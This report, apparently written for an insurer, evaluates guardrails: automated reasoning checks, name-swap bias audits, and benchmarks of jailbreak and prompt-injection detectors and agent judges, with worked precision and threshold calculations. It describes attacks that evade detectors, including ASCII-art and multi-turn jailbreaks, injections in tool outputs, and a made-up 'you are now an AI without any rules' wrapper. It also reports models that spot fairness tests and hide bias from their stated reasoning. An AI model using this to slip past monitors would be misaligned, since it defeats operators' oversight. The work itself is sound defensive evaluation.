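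Without the second rule, the solver could neither prove the chatbot's answer nor rule it out, because "You get a refund within 14 days" doesn't strictly cover what happens on day 15. The solver labels such an answer "satisfiable". An answer that leaves out a condition gets the same result. If a customer bought a policy 10 days ago and doesn't mention whether they've made a claim, a plain "yes" could be right or wrong. The software returns an example of each case, and the chatbot could use them to ask whether the customer has made a claim. A sentence-by-sentence groundedness check might pass the "yes", because nothing in it conflicts with the booklet.

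The solver doesn't make logical mistakes, but the language models can mistranslate. If the customer writes "about three weeks ago", for example, the models have to turn this into 21 days. AWS therefore advises companies to describe each term in detail, including the ways people are likely to express it.

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, gives a very different impression. They ran 563 answers through the system three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The system approved only 169 of the 1,131 good answers and wrongly approved 10 of the 558 bad ones. As a detector of bad answers, it had a detection rate of 98.2% and a false positive rate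 of 85.1%. The paper reports 99.4% "soundness", but this is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a program that approved nothing would score 100%.

An and colleagues argue that in a regulated industry a wrong approval is far worse than a delay, and that the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person. On policies from six real businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers the system approved from 9% to 46%.

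Having people correct the rules helps too. The test above used rules that nobody had checked. In a smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human work raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and removed both wrong approvals. The people doing this work also found an ambiguity in the policy, which offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that automate some of these corrections.

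The remaining limits are practical. An and colleagues put the average delay at 5 to 15 seconds. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the check works only in English, can't handle streamed answers and reports problems without blocking anything. It also ignores anything the rules have no term for. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the check might approve this if no rule covers whether the note is real. Outdated rules can also lead to wrong results.

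The insurer could reasonably use Automated Reasoning for refunds and eligibility, where the rules are clear and staff can take over. It would be a poor choice for general questions, because staff would also have to handle most of the correct answers.

### Why one answer seldom reveals bias

Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant whether to refer a claim for a stolen bicycle to the fraud team, and the assistant says yes because the receipt is missing. The answer is defensible, but the handler cannot tell whether the assistant would have said no if the claimant had had a different name.

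A classifier can catch biased wording, like the age discrimination in SafeGPT's performance review, but this answer contains no such wording. Asking the model for its reasons may not help. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that five of seven models favoured women in hiring decisions without mentioning this in their stated reasoning.

To find such a bias, the company runs a matched test. It submits the same case twice, changing only the name, sex or ethnicity, and repeats this over many cases. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them identical résumés under different names.

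Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 language models. They used 6,006 real job postings and made four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model read one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave these results:

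| Decision by GPT-3.5 | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision for both candidates | 22,628 |
| Yes only to the White-named candidate | 953 |
| Yes only to the Black-named candidate | 443 |

GPT-3.5's gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. In a field experiment with large American employers, the gap was 1.6 points. If 10,000 people from each group applied, GPT-3.5's gap would mean about 212 fewer interviews for applicants with Black names.

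The name made no difference in 94% of the pairs. A company that tested 100 pairs would expect only about six to differ, with perhaps four favouring one group and two the other, a split that could easily be chance. The bias becomes clear only with thousands of pairs.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction unfair, and suspect that changes in how companies train their models caused the reversal.

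### A test that the model recognises

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias. They sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. When models ranked several candidates, the effect of being listed first was at least as large as any effect of race.

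The two studies conflict less than they seem to. They mostly tested different models, and the gaps Gao and colleagues found in recent models were generally small. The largest gap by race came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their test by adding artificial disparities to the data. The test reliably detected large disparities but not the smallest, so their result doesn't rule out a small bias.

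They also found that models detect obvious tests. A model given four applications that were identical except for the names ranked them all equal, and when asked what the request was for, its answer was usually a fairness test. A matched test should therefore look like ordinary work, either by presenting one case at a time or by using candidates who also differ in other ways.

A test that finds no bias based on names doesn't rule out bias based on other cues, such as dialect or, in an insurer's case, an address. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same demographic group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways.

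The insurer could test its own assistant by taking several thousand past claims, changing the names, and comparing how often the assistant recommends a fraud referral. It should use the same model and instructions as its staff, and repeat the test whenever either changes. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models favoured White names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and showed no clear gap by 2026.

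## How well do detectors do in independent tests?

In what is probably the broadest independent comparison so far, the best detectors caught more than nine in ten harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. No detector was best at catching all three, and the one that caught the most jailbreaks also flagged most of the harmless prompts in the same test. Published results often disagree because testers chose different harmless prompts or defined attacks differently.

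### What BELLS-O tested

Waibl and colleagues used their benchmark, BELLS-O, to measure the detection rate, false positive rate, delay and cost of 33 detectors from 17 developers. Some were dedicated detectors, such as Llama Guard 4 and PIGuard, and others general-purpose models used as judges, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the researchers is a detector vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute supported the work with a grant.

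The benchmark has four parts:

- **Harmful requests:** 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones.
- **Harmful answers:** 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and 300 harmless ones.
- **Jailbreaks:** 17,104 harmful prompts and 1,945 harmless ones, from four collections.
- **Prompt injection:** 462 injections and 1,766 harmless prompts, from two public collections.

Many of the jailbreak prompts are variations on the same requests. The researchers made about 6,400 of them by applying 13 techniques to 720 requests. They made about 9,000 more by disguising eleven requests in hundreds of ways. Only one of the eleven was harmless.

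Even a neutral tester can favour one detector by accident. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97% on harmful requests, well ahead of the other detectors. The researchers were suspicious because they had used another Mistral model to write some of the test prompts. When they had a different model paraphrase those prompts, the Mistral detector's score fell to 94%, while the other detectors' scores barely changed. The Mistral detector had apparently been responding to the writing style of the other Mistral model.

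The table shows some of the final results.

| Test | Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| Harmful requests | Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard 8B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
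| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.07 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | Free tier |

(For jailbreaks and prompt injection, the times and costs are averages over both tests. The times for Qwen3Guard and PIGuard leave out network delay.)

### Harmful requests and answers

Qwen3Guard did very well at detecting harmful requests, catching 94.9% of them. This rate counts its middle verdict, "controversial", as harmful, and falls to 82.3% if the company lets controversial prompts through. It flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, which is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 1.3%.

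The stricter setting caused no false alarms in this test, but the researchers had deliberately left out borderline requests, such as a crime novelist's question about Victorian poisons. Those requests are the most likely to cause false alarms, so an insurer that adopted the strict setting because of this result could get more of them than it expected.

Some well-known detectors did much worse. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 74.1% of harmful requests, and ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard model from Google, caught 18.3%. A detector can also do much worse in one category than it does on average. In the category that includes scams and fraud, which would matter more to an insurer than to most companies, Qwen3Guard caught 93% of requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 50% and OpenAI's service caught 38%. A company should therefore check the scores for the categories it needs before looking at the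 overall ranking.

A more capable general-purpose model isn't necessarily a better judge. Ministral 3B, the small Mistral model from the first run, caught 92.9% of harmful requests in the final results, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74.0%. All the judges were given the same instruction, which may have suited some better than others.

Some judges also failed to give an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b returned no usable verdict on about a fifth of the prompts in this test. Waibl and colleagues left these cases out of the scores, but a company would have to decide whether to let those prompts through.

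Overall, the best dedicated detectors and the best general-purpose judges caught about the same share of harmful content. The main difference was speed, since the typical dedicated detector was about five times as fast. Cost mattered less than speed. If the insurer's chatbot received 10,000 messages a day, checking them with GPT-5.2 would cost roughly $10 a day at the rate in the jailbreak test, but it would delay each message by more than a second.

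### Jailbreaks

Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught more jailbreaks than any other system in the test, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. The other four dedicated detectors flagged fewer, but the median false positive rate across all five was still 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for the 14 general-purpose judges.

Dedicated detectors seem to rely on wording that people associate with jailbreaks, so they miss harmful requests without it and flag harmless ones that have it. When a jailbreak used a story, a role or a claim of authority, the median detection rate was 70.5% for dedicated detectors and 85.9% for general-purpose judges. Harmful requests buried among harmless questions have little of that wording, and for these the median was about 6% for dedicated detectors and around 90% for the judges.

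Neither kind of detector reliably caught attacks written in ASCII art, which spells out words as pictures made of keyboard characters. The median detection rate across all 19 systems was 11.6%, and the two detectors that caught most of these attacks also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

Newer general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 had a lower false positive rate than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%) but also a lower detection rate (86.4% against 90.5%). The general-purpose models in the test all came out by the end of March 2026, and the researchers set their reasoning to the minimum. Current models set to reason for longer could well do better, though they would be slower.

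### Does a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper count?

Every harmless prompt in the jailbreak test was an innocent request in a jailbreak "wrapper", the text that normally disguises a harmful request. A made-up example is a message that tells the chatbot it is now an AI without any rules, then asks for a banana bread recipe. Waibl and colleagues label such a prompt harmless because they "evaluate harmful intent rather than adversarial form", so a detector that flags it has produced a false positive.

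A company could, however, reasonably want a detector to flag a jailbreak even when the request inside it is harmless. Few people use a jailbreak to ask for banana bread unless they are testing whether it works, and someone who finds one that works can then use it for a harmful request. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to treat any explicit attempt to override the model's instructions as malicious, whatever the request. The benchmark's own design partly fits this view, since it includes jailbreaks without checking whether they work on any particular model, because a detector should block anything that could be dangerous.

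Changing the labelling rule reverses the detectors' ranking. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, all in jailbreak wrappers, and each detector flags them at its average rate in BELLS-O. The last two columns show how often each detector would be right under each rule.

| Detector | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Right if only harmful requests count as attacks | Right if every wrapper counts as an attack |
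|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 87% | 45% |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 57% | 66% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 57% | 89% |

For example, given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, Lakera Guard would correctly flag 95.3 of the harmful ones and pass 18.1 of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 57% (113.4 out of 200). If every wrapper counts as an attack, its flags on the other 81.9 harmless requests would also be correct, and its accuracy would be 89% (177.2 out of 200).

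This comparison is somewhat unfair to the general-purpose judges, because the researchers instructed them to detect harm, and a company that wanted to flag wrappers would instruct them to detect wrappers. The average false positive rates are also less reliable than they look, because one of the three collections behind them contains just one harmless sentence, disguised in 836 ways. Lakera Guard flagged 95.9% of those versions, compared with 53.6% of the prompts in the collection that started from 100 different harmless requests.

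The dispute over labels doesn't explain all of Lakera Guard's false alarms. With its default settings, it flagged 20.3% of the 300 ordinary harmless requests without wrappers in the harmful-content test, while GPT-5.2 flagged 0.3%. PIGuard wasn't part of that test, but it flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts in the prompt injection test, compared with Lakera Guard's 14.4%. An insurer that wants to catch every wrapper might therefore still prefer PIGuard, even though PIGuard would miss about a third of them.

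For a general writing assistant, the BELLS-O rule is probably better, because staff have plenty of innocent reasons to ask for role-play. The case for flagging wrappers is stronger at the insurer's public chatbot, which has a narrow job, though it would still flag the occasional customer who asks for harmless role-play.

### Why other tests find so few false alarms

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower false positive rate for Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's guard model. It flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. The paper presents a way to run detectors on encrypted prompts, so that the company running the model can't read them. The encrypted detectors gave the same verdicts as the ordinary versions 99.7% of the time, so the result should also hold for Llama Guard 3 without encryption.

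Most of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. Of the 1,805 prompts, 805 came from AlpacaEval, a general test of how well models follow instructions, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 11 of them. The other 1,000 came from OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses too much, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 22 of those. Some OR-Bench prompts may sound alarming, but the collection doesn't consist of harmless requests placed inside jailbreak prompts.

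The two studies agree where they measure similar things. In BELLS-O, Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.0% of ordinary harmless requests, close to the 1.83% for its predecessor in the other study. The difference between ordinary and wrapped prompts also appears within a single detector. GPT-5.2's false positive rate rose from 0.3% on ordinary requests to 15.9% on wrapped ones. A vendor's advertised false positive rate below 2% may be accurate, but the buyer needs to know what kind of harmless prompts were used to measure it.

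Min and colleagues also measured how much Llama Guard 3 helped by sending six kinds of jailbreak to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The detector blocked an average of 61.3% of the attempts, but the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer fell only from 11.0% to 7.1%.

The model already refused most of the jailbreaks, and many of the prompts the detector caught would have failed anyway. If the detector and the model had failed independently, only about 5% of attempts would have succeeded. Jailbreaks that get past the model therefore seem more likely than others to get past the detector too.

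The worst result was for attacks spread over several messages. Llama Guard 3 let 98.5% of those conversations through, and the attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time without the detector and 16.2% with it. BELLS-O doesn't include attacks of this kind, so its figures can't show whether newer detectors handle them better.

### Prompt injection and unfamiliar data

PIGuard detected a high share of prompt injections and raised very few false alarms. It looks like the best choice for the insurer's employee assistant, although detection rates differed greatly between the two collections in the test.

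| Detector | Detection rate, Malignant collection | Detection rate, deepset collection |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.0% | 36.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 93.5% | 22.8% |

Prompt Guard 2 scored 93.5% on one collection and 22.8% on the other, so a seller and a competitor could both quote accurate figures that give very different impressions. Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition of an attack may explain part of the difference. PIGuard held up much better, but both collections are public, so its developers could have trained it on them or on very similar prompts.

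General-purpose judges caught at most 69.2% of the injections. Waibl and colleagues had asked these models to look for harm, and they note that asking about injection might narrow the gap. Fomin found that a judge's accuracy varied with the wording of its instruction, so the 69.2% may be a poor guide to how well a judge could detect injections if asked to look for them.

Fomin's larger concern is whether a detector still works on kinds of data that were absent from its training. The AUC of the probe on Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.912 on datasets left out of its training. Across the four models in the study, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

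Testing only on held-out prompts, as developers often do, didn't prevent inflated results here. The AUC was 0.997 on prompts held out from six of the collections used in training. New prompts from the same collection still share its layout and style, and Fomin found that a classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

Accuracy also fell on the collections that mixed attacks with harmless text, by an average of 12.5 points when the probe hadn't trained on the collection. For individual collections, the loss ranged from about 1 point to 25. The mixed collections are an important check because the others could have skewed the overall result. Six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so the probe could classify their contents by recognising the source. Fomin also tried several standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight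 in training, but none eliminated the loss.

No public collection contains the insurer's claims emails, so those emails are unfamiliar data for every detector on the market. To find out how much accuracy a detector will lose on them, the insurer would have to run it on a sample of its own mail, with some injected instructions added, and count the errors.

All of these tests also use fixed prompts, and attackers who adapt to a particular detector do much better than fixed test sets suggest.

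### Injections aimed at agents

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested Llama Guard 3 as a check on what an agent is about to do. On a curated set of policy violations, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted items. On injections from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, it flagged 54% of the injections and wrongly blocked 10% of the permitted items.

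The AgentDojo test was small, with 35 injected goals and 97 legitimate tasks. The 54% figure represents 19 out of 35, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. But the result is consistent with Llama Guard's weakness on indirect injections, described earlier. Ray concludes that a company can't tell from a product's guardrail label how well it will recognise the violations that company cares about.

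The detector also received only the text of each goal, without the conversation or document it came from. "Forward the claim file to this address" is a normal instruction from a claims handler but an attack if it appears in a garage's invoice, and no detector can tell which it is from the sentence alone.

Ray therefore ran another test with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same action and the same instruction, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from a tool's output, such as a retrieved document. A judge with about 7 billion parameters rated the tool version as riskier in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs, and one with half a billion parameters did so in all 123. Knowing where an instruction came from can help a lot, but only if the judge is good enough to use the information. The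 test covers three models from one family and an artificial choice, so it doesn't show how accurate such a judge would be on real traffic.

A detector's score on a list of prompts isn't enough to tell how well it protects a working agent. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks that contained injected instructions, first without a detector and then with a judge checking each tool call before it ran.

| Set-up | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
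|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In 560 ordinary office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a detector, so the smaller judge cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3% for no benefit. The larger judge interfered much less, but the drop in successful attacks from 45 to 30 could be due to chance. Its threshold was also higher, so the table doesn't show that smaller judges are safer.

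Blocking an action can cause an attack to succeed. In a repeat of 389 of these tasks, five attacks succeeded only with the smaller judge in place, while 34 succeeded only without it. After a blocked call, the agent tried something else, which was sometimes what the attacker wanted. The agent was a small model that failed most of its tasks even when left alone, so a stronger one might behave quite differently. To learn how a detector will affect its assistant, an insurer should test the two together.

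### When a vendor runs the test

*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares the safety performance, cost and delay of a newer kind of detector, TypeSafe's Jev decision models, with those of Red Hat's more established guardrails. Red Hat, a business software company, published the comparison in October. Karo and ToxSec explain in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security* that Jev returns a decision of a fixed type with a probability attached, where an ordinary language model would write free text. Jev is meant to be fast and cheap enough to check every action an agent takes.

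Those are sensible things to measure, but Red Hat has a commercial interest in one side of the comparison. It can choose the prompts, settings and thresholds, and even honest choices can change the ranking. Waibl and colleagues make a similar point about the AI Guardrails Index, a 2025 comparison of 24 systems. Its publisher sells guardrails and lists its own products at the top of most categories. A vendor's comparison can still help an insurer decide which products to try, especially if the vendor publishes its test prompts so that the insurer can add prompts of its own.

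## How many false alarms follow, and where should the threshold sit?

Attacks are so much rarer than ordinary prompts that even an accurate detector's alarms can be mostly false. The right threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks each do, and it can differ a hundredfold between a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that pays claims.

### Three thousand false alarms a day

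Suppose the insurer's systems handle 1,000,000 prompts a day and 100 of them are hostile. In the BELLS-O prompt injection test, PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. At those rates it would catch about 92 of the 100 attacks and also flag about 3,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Its precision would be 92 / (92 + 3,000), or about 3%. In general,

precision = *s* × *D* / (*s* × *D* + (1 − *s*) × *F*)

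where *s* is the share of prompts that are hostile, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false positive rate.

Lakera Guard, with 95.6% detection and 14.4% false positives, would flag about 144,000 harmless prompts a day. It would catch three or four more attacks than PIGuard, with roughly 40,000 extra false alarms for each additional attack caught.

For half of all flags to be correct, false alarms can't outnumber the attacks caught. With 92 attacks caught, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000. The BELLS-O test couldn't have confirmed a rate that low because it had only 1,766 harmless prompts for injection. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a true rate as high as about 0.2%. A vendor would need roughly 40,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms to support a claim of 0.009%.

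The result depends heavily on the assumed share of hostile prompts.

| Hostile share | Precision of PIGuard | Precision of Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.7% | 86.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the insurer) | 3.0% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.007% |

### The real share is a guess

The insurer's 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and tests tend to use a far higher share of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They expect the real share of hijacked sessions to be small, but don't know it either. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated that the precision of a detector that did very well on their standard test would fall from 89.3% when one prompt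 in ten is an injection to 7.0% when one in 1,000 is.

The kind of harmless traffic matters about as much. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31.3% in another, which included harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 32% of the sessions it flagged would be actual hijacks on the first kind of traffic, and 5.4% on the second.

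False alarm rates can be even higher on long documents. In *LongPIBench* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% of harmless items in a résumé-screening task and 95% in an email-summary task. Its predecessor flagged only 1% of the harmless emails but missed 98% of the attacks.

A very narrow detector can have good precision even when attacks are extremely rare. In the phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues, 48% of the matching pages contained planted instructions, although fewer than one page in 100,000 was a real case. But such a search misses instructions that are worded differently.

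### Deriving the threshold from two costs

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often prompts are harmful, so that 20% of prompts scoring 0.2 are harmful. If a detector is calibrated, the losses from a false alarm, *A*, and from a miss, *M*, determine the best threshold.

Let *p* be the probability that a prompt is harmful. Flagging it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so flagging costs (1 − *p*) × *A* on average. Letting it through costs *p* × *M* on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which rearranges to

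*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

The first example is the public chatbot, with invented costs. A false alarm sends a customer to the telephone helpline, which costs the insurer $5. A miss costs $20 on average, because the chatbot can't change anything and most successful attacks produce at worst an embarrassing screenshot. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 20), or 20%.

Suppose the insurer lets its employee assistant pay claims. A false alarm makes a claims handler spend a minute or two confirming a payment, which costs $2. A successful attack costs $10,000, but only one missed attack in ten succeeds, so a miss costs $1,000 on average. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 1,000), or about 0.2%.

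With the insurer's assumed traffic, a flag from PIGuard means a 3% chance of an attack. That easily justifies asking a claims handler to confirm a payment, but it doesn't justify turning a customer away. A flag from Lakera Guard means a 0.07% chance and wouldn't justify either. (The cost of a false alarm also depends on the response, since a warning is cheaper than a refusal.)

### Why a score of 0.9 isn't 90%

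A company can't simply type 20% or 0.2% into the detector's settings, because the scores reflect the much larger share of attacks in the training data. The correction is easiest with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

real odds = score odds × (odds of an attack in real traffic / odds of an attack in the training data)

If half the training examples were attacks, the training odds are 1. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, and the odds of an attack in the insurer's traffic are 1 to 9,999. The real odds of an attack at that score are therefore 9 / 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. For the real probability to reach 20%, the threshold would have to be about 0.9996 for the chatbot and about 0.95 for the payment agent.

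Few detectors have scores that are accurate enough for this. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times from different random starting points, and the threshold that worked best in validation ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. They also tested it on 1,472 harmless prompts, many about security topics, and in one run 32.1% of these scored 0.9 or higher. Recalibrating the scores roughly halved the error in the probabilities on ordinary test data, but the false positive rate on the 1,472 prompts stayed at 38%. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem either. On the prompts from public collections, they couldn't get the false positive rate below about 23% while keeping good overall accuracy.

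*Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines the opposite error, in which a detector gives a real attack a low probability and the company takes the score as evidence of safety. The cost rule can't prevent this error because it uses the same wrong probability.

Many companies will do better to set the threshold by the number of flags they can review. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. An insurer that receives a million prompts a day and has staff to review 200 flags could run the detector on its own logs and choose the score that only 0.02% of prompts exceed. The insurer doesn't need calibrated scores to do this, but it won't learn whether 200 is the right number.

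### A second check

Before acting on PIGuard's 3,092 daily flags, the insurer could send them to a slower and more careful detector. Suppose this second detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts. If the two detectors make their mistakes independently, the result is:

| | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 92 | 3,000 | 3% |
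| After the second check | 83 | 150 | 36% |

Precision is now above the chatbot's 20% threshold, so the chatbot could reasonably refuse these prompts. But 17 attacks a day now get through instead of 8.

According to *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described two-stage systems like Anthropic's probe and classifier. OpenAI's version for biological misuse has a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the answer.

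The figure of 150 false alarms is probably too low. It assumes that the second detector is no more likely to wrongly flag these 3,000 harmless prompts than any others, but the first detector has already flagged them as attacks. The best-performing detector in Shire and Kim's comparison flagged about 1.3% of harmless prompts in the standard test and 38% of the difficult ones. All seven detectors flagged between 15% and 80% of the difficult set. Even a simple list of patterns, which caught only 3.5% of attacks in the standard test, flagged 23% of it, so detectors that work quite differently can evidently react to the same vocabulary.

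If the second detector repeated half of PIGuard's false alarms, 1,500 would remain and precision would be about 5%. To keep precision above the chatbot's 20%, the second detector could repeat no more than about 11% of PIGuard's false alarms. It is more likely to achieve this if it has information the first one lacks, such as where a suspicious sentence came from.

The first check also limits what the whole system can catch. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this on malicious web requests, which aren't prompts but pose a similar problem. Jev on its own flagged 98% of recent exploits for closer examination. When a cheap set of rules passed only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev, the figure fell to 73%, because the rules gave many unfamiliar attacks a low score and those attacks never reached Jev.

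### Sending on only the uncertain prompts

A company can also use the second detector only for doubtful cases, rather than to confirm every flag. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a Google design that sets two thresholds on a probe's score and sends prompts that score between them to a language model. The larger the share of prompts sent on, the more extra computing the design needs.

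This arrangement doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 2,210 requests in which a second model judged those that scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The system caught 94.4% of harmful requests, but it also flagged 14.8% of harmless ones. Its precision was still 98.4%, because about 2,000 of the 2,210 requests were harmful. In the insurer's traffic, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.06%.

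Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, tested a similar design in more detail. A quick classifier first estimates the probability that a prompt breaks the rules. If the probability that it does, or that it doesn't, is at least 70%, the classifier's answer is final. Otherwise, a model with 322 million parameters classifies the prompt. Chen chose the 70% cutoff on separate data, subject to a limit on delay, and weighted a false alarm more than twice as heavily as a miss. That weighting suits a service where people ask innocent questions about crimes, but a payment agent would need misses to count more than false alarms.

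The main test had 607 Chinese prompts, of which 238 were harmless. Many of the harmless ones used alarming terms, as in a question about whether posting radical slogans is a crime. The larger model, working alone, caught 363 of the 369 violations and flagged one harmless prompt. Before Chen trained it on questions like these, it had flagged 85 harmless prompts.

One false alarm in 238 is a rate of 0.42%, but with so few prompts the true rate could plausibly be from 0.07% to 2.34%. At the insurer's volume, that means 700 to 23,400 false alarms a day. There is less evidence for the two-stage system. Chen ran it live on 130 prompts, 48 of them harmless, and it raised no false alarms. But in an offline test on 635 prompts, the same cutoff gave a false positive rate of 2.5%.

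The larger model also did much worse on unfamiliar material. It flagged 279 of 1,406 harmless questions (19.8%) from an outside Chinese benchmark, even after Chen had added more general examples to its training. COGNIT-Guard therefore shows that training on a company's own difficult cases can greatly reduce false alarms on similar cases, but not that the design would work on an insurer's mail.

### Checking fewer things

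The insurer can also raise precision without changing the detector by checking only prompts that could lead to serious harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for deepfake defences, because limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked. The paper also notes that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm leads to a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

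Suppose 10,000 of the insurer's million prompts lead to a payment or an email to an outsider, and 50 of the 100 attacks are among them. If PIGuard checked only those prompts, it would catch about 46 attacks and raise about 30 false alarms, a precision of 61%. The other 50 attacks would go unchecked, which is acceptable only if they can't do much damage.

### Delay and price

Automated checks are cheap compared with people's time. On the BELLS-O injection test, PIGuard cost Waibl and colleagues about $0.02 per 1,000 prompts, so checking a million prompts a day would cost about $19. At the $1.05 per 1,000 reported earlier, GPT-5.2 would cost $1,050 a day if it checked every prompt, but only about $3 a day if it checked just the ones PIGuard flagged. This second check would add 1.25 seconds to about one prompt in 300.

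If employees spent two minutes on each of PIGuard's 3,092 flags instead, the insurer would need 103 hours a day, or about 13 full-time staff. They would see about 33 false alarms for every real attack, and would presumably start dismissing flags without reading them properly. An ideal second check would leave 233 flags, which one person could review in a working day.

A cascade doesn't always save enough time for customers to notice. Chen's two-stage system took 42 milliseconds per prompt on average, and the quick classifier accounted for 39 of them. Sending every prompt straight to the larger model would have taken about 51 milliseconds, including the time to reach it.

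### What over-blocking does to users

False alarms are likely to fall mainly on people whose work involves suspicious wording, such as the insurer's fraud investigators and security team. A false positive rate of 0.3% would be easier to tolerate if the alarms were spread evenly across employees. One of Shire and Kim's simpler detectors scored a request for help writing an attack-resistant system prompt at 0.85.

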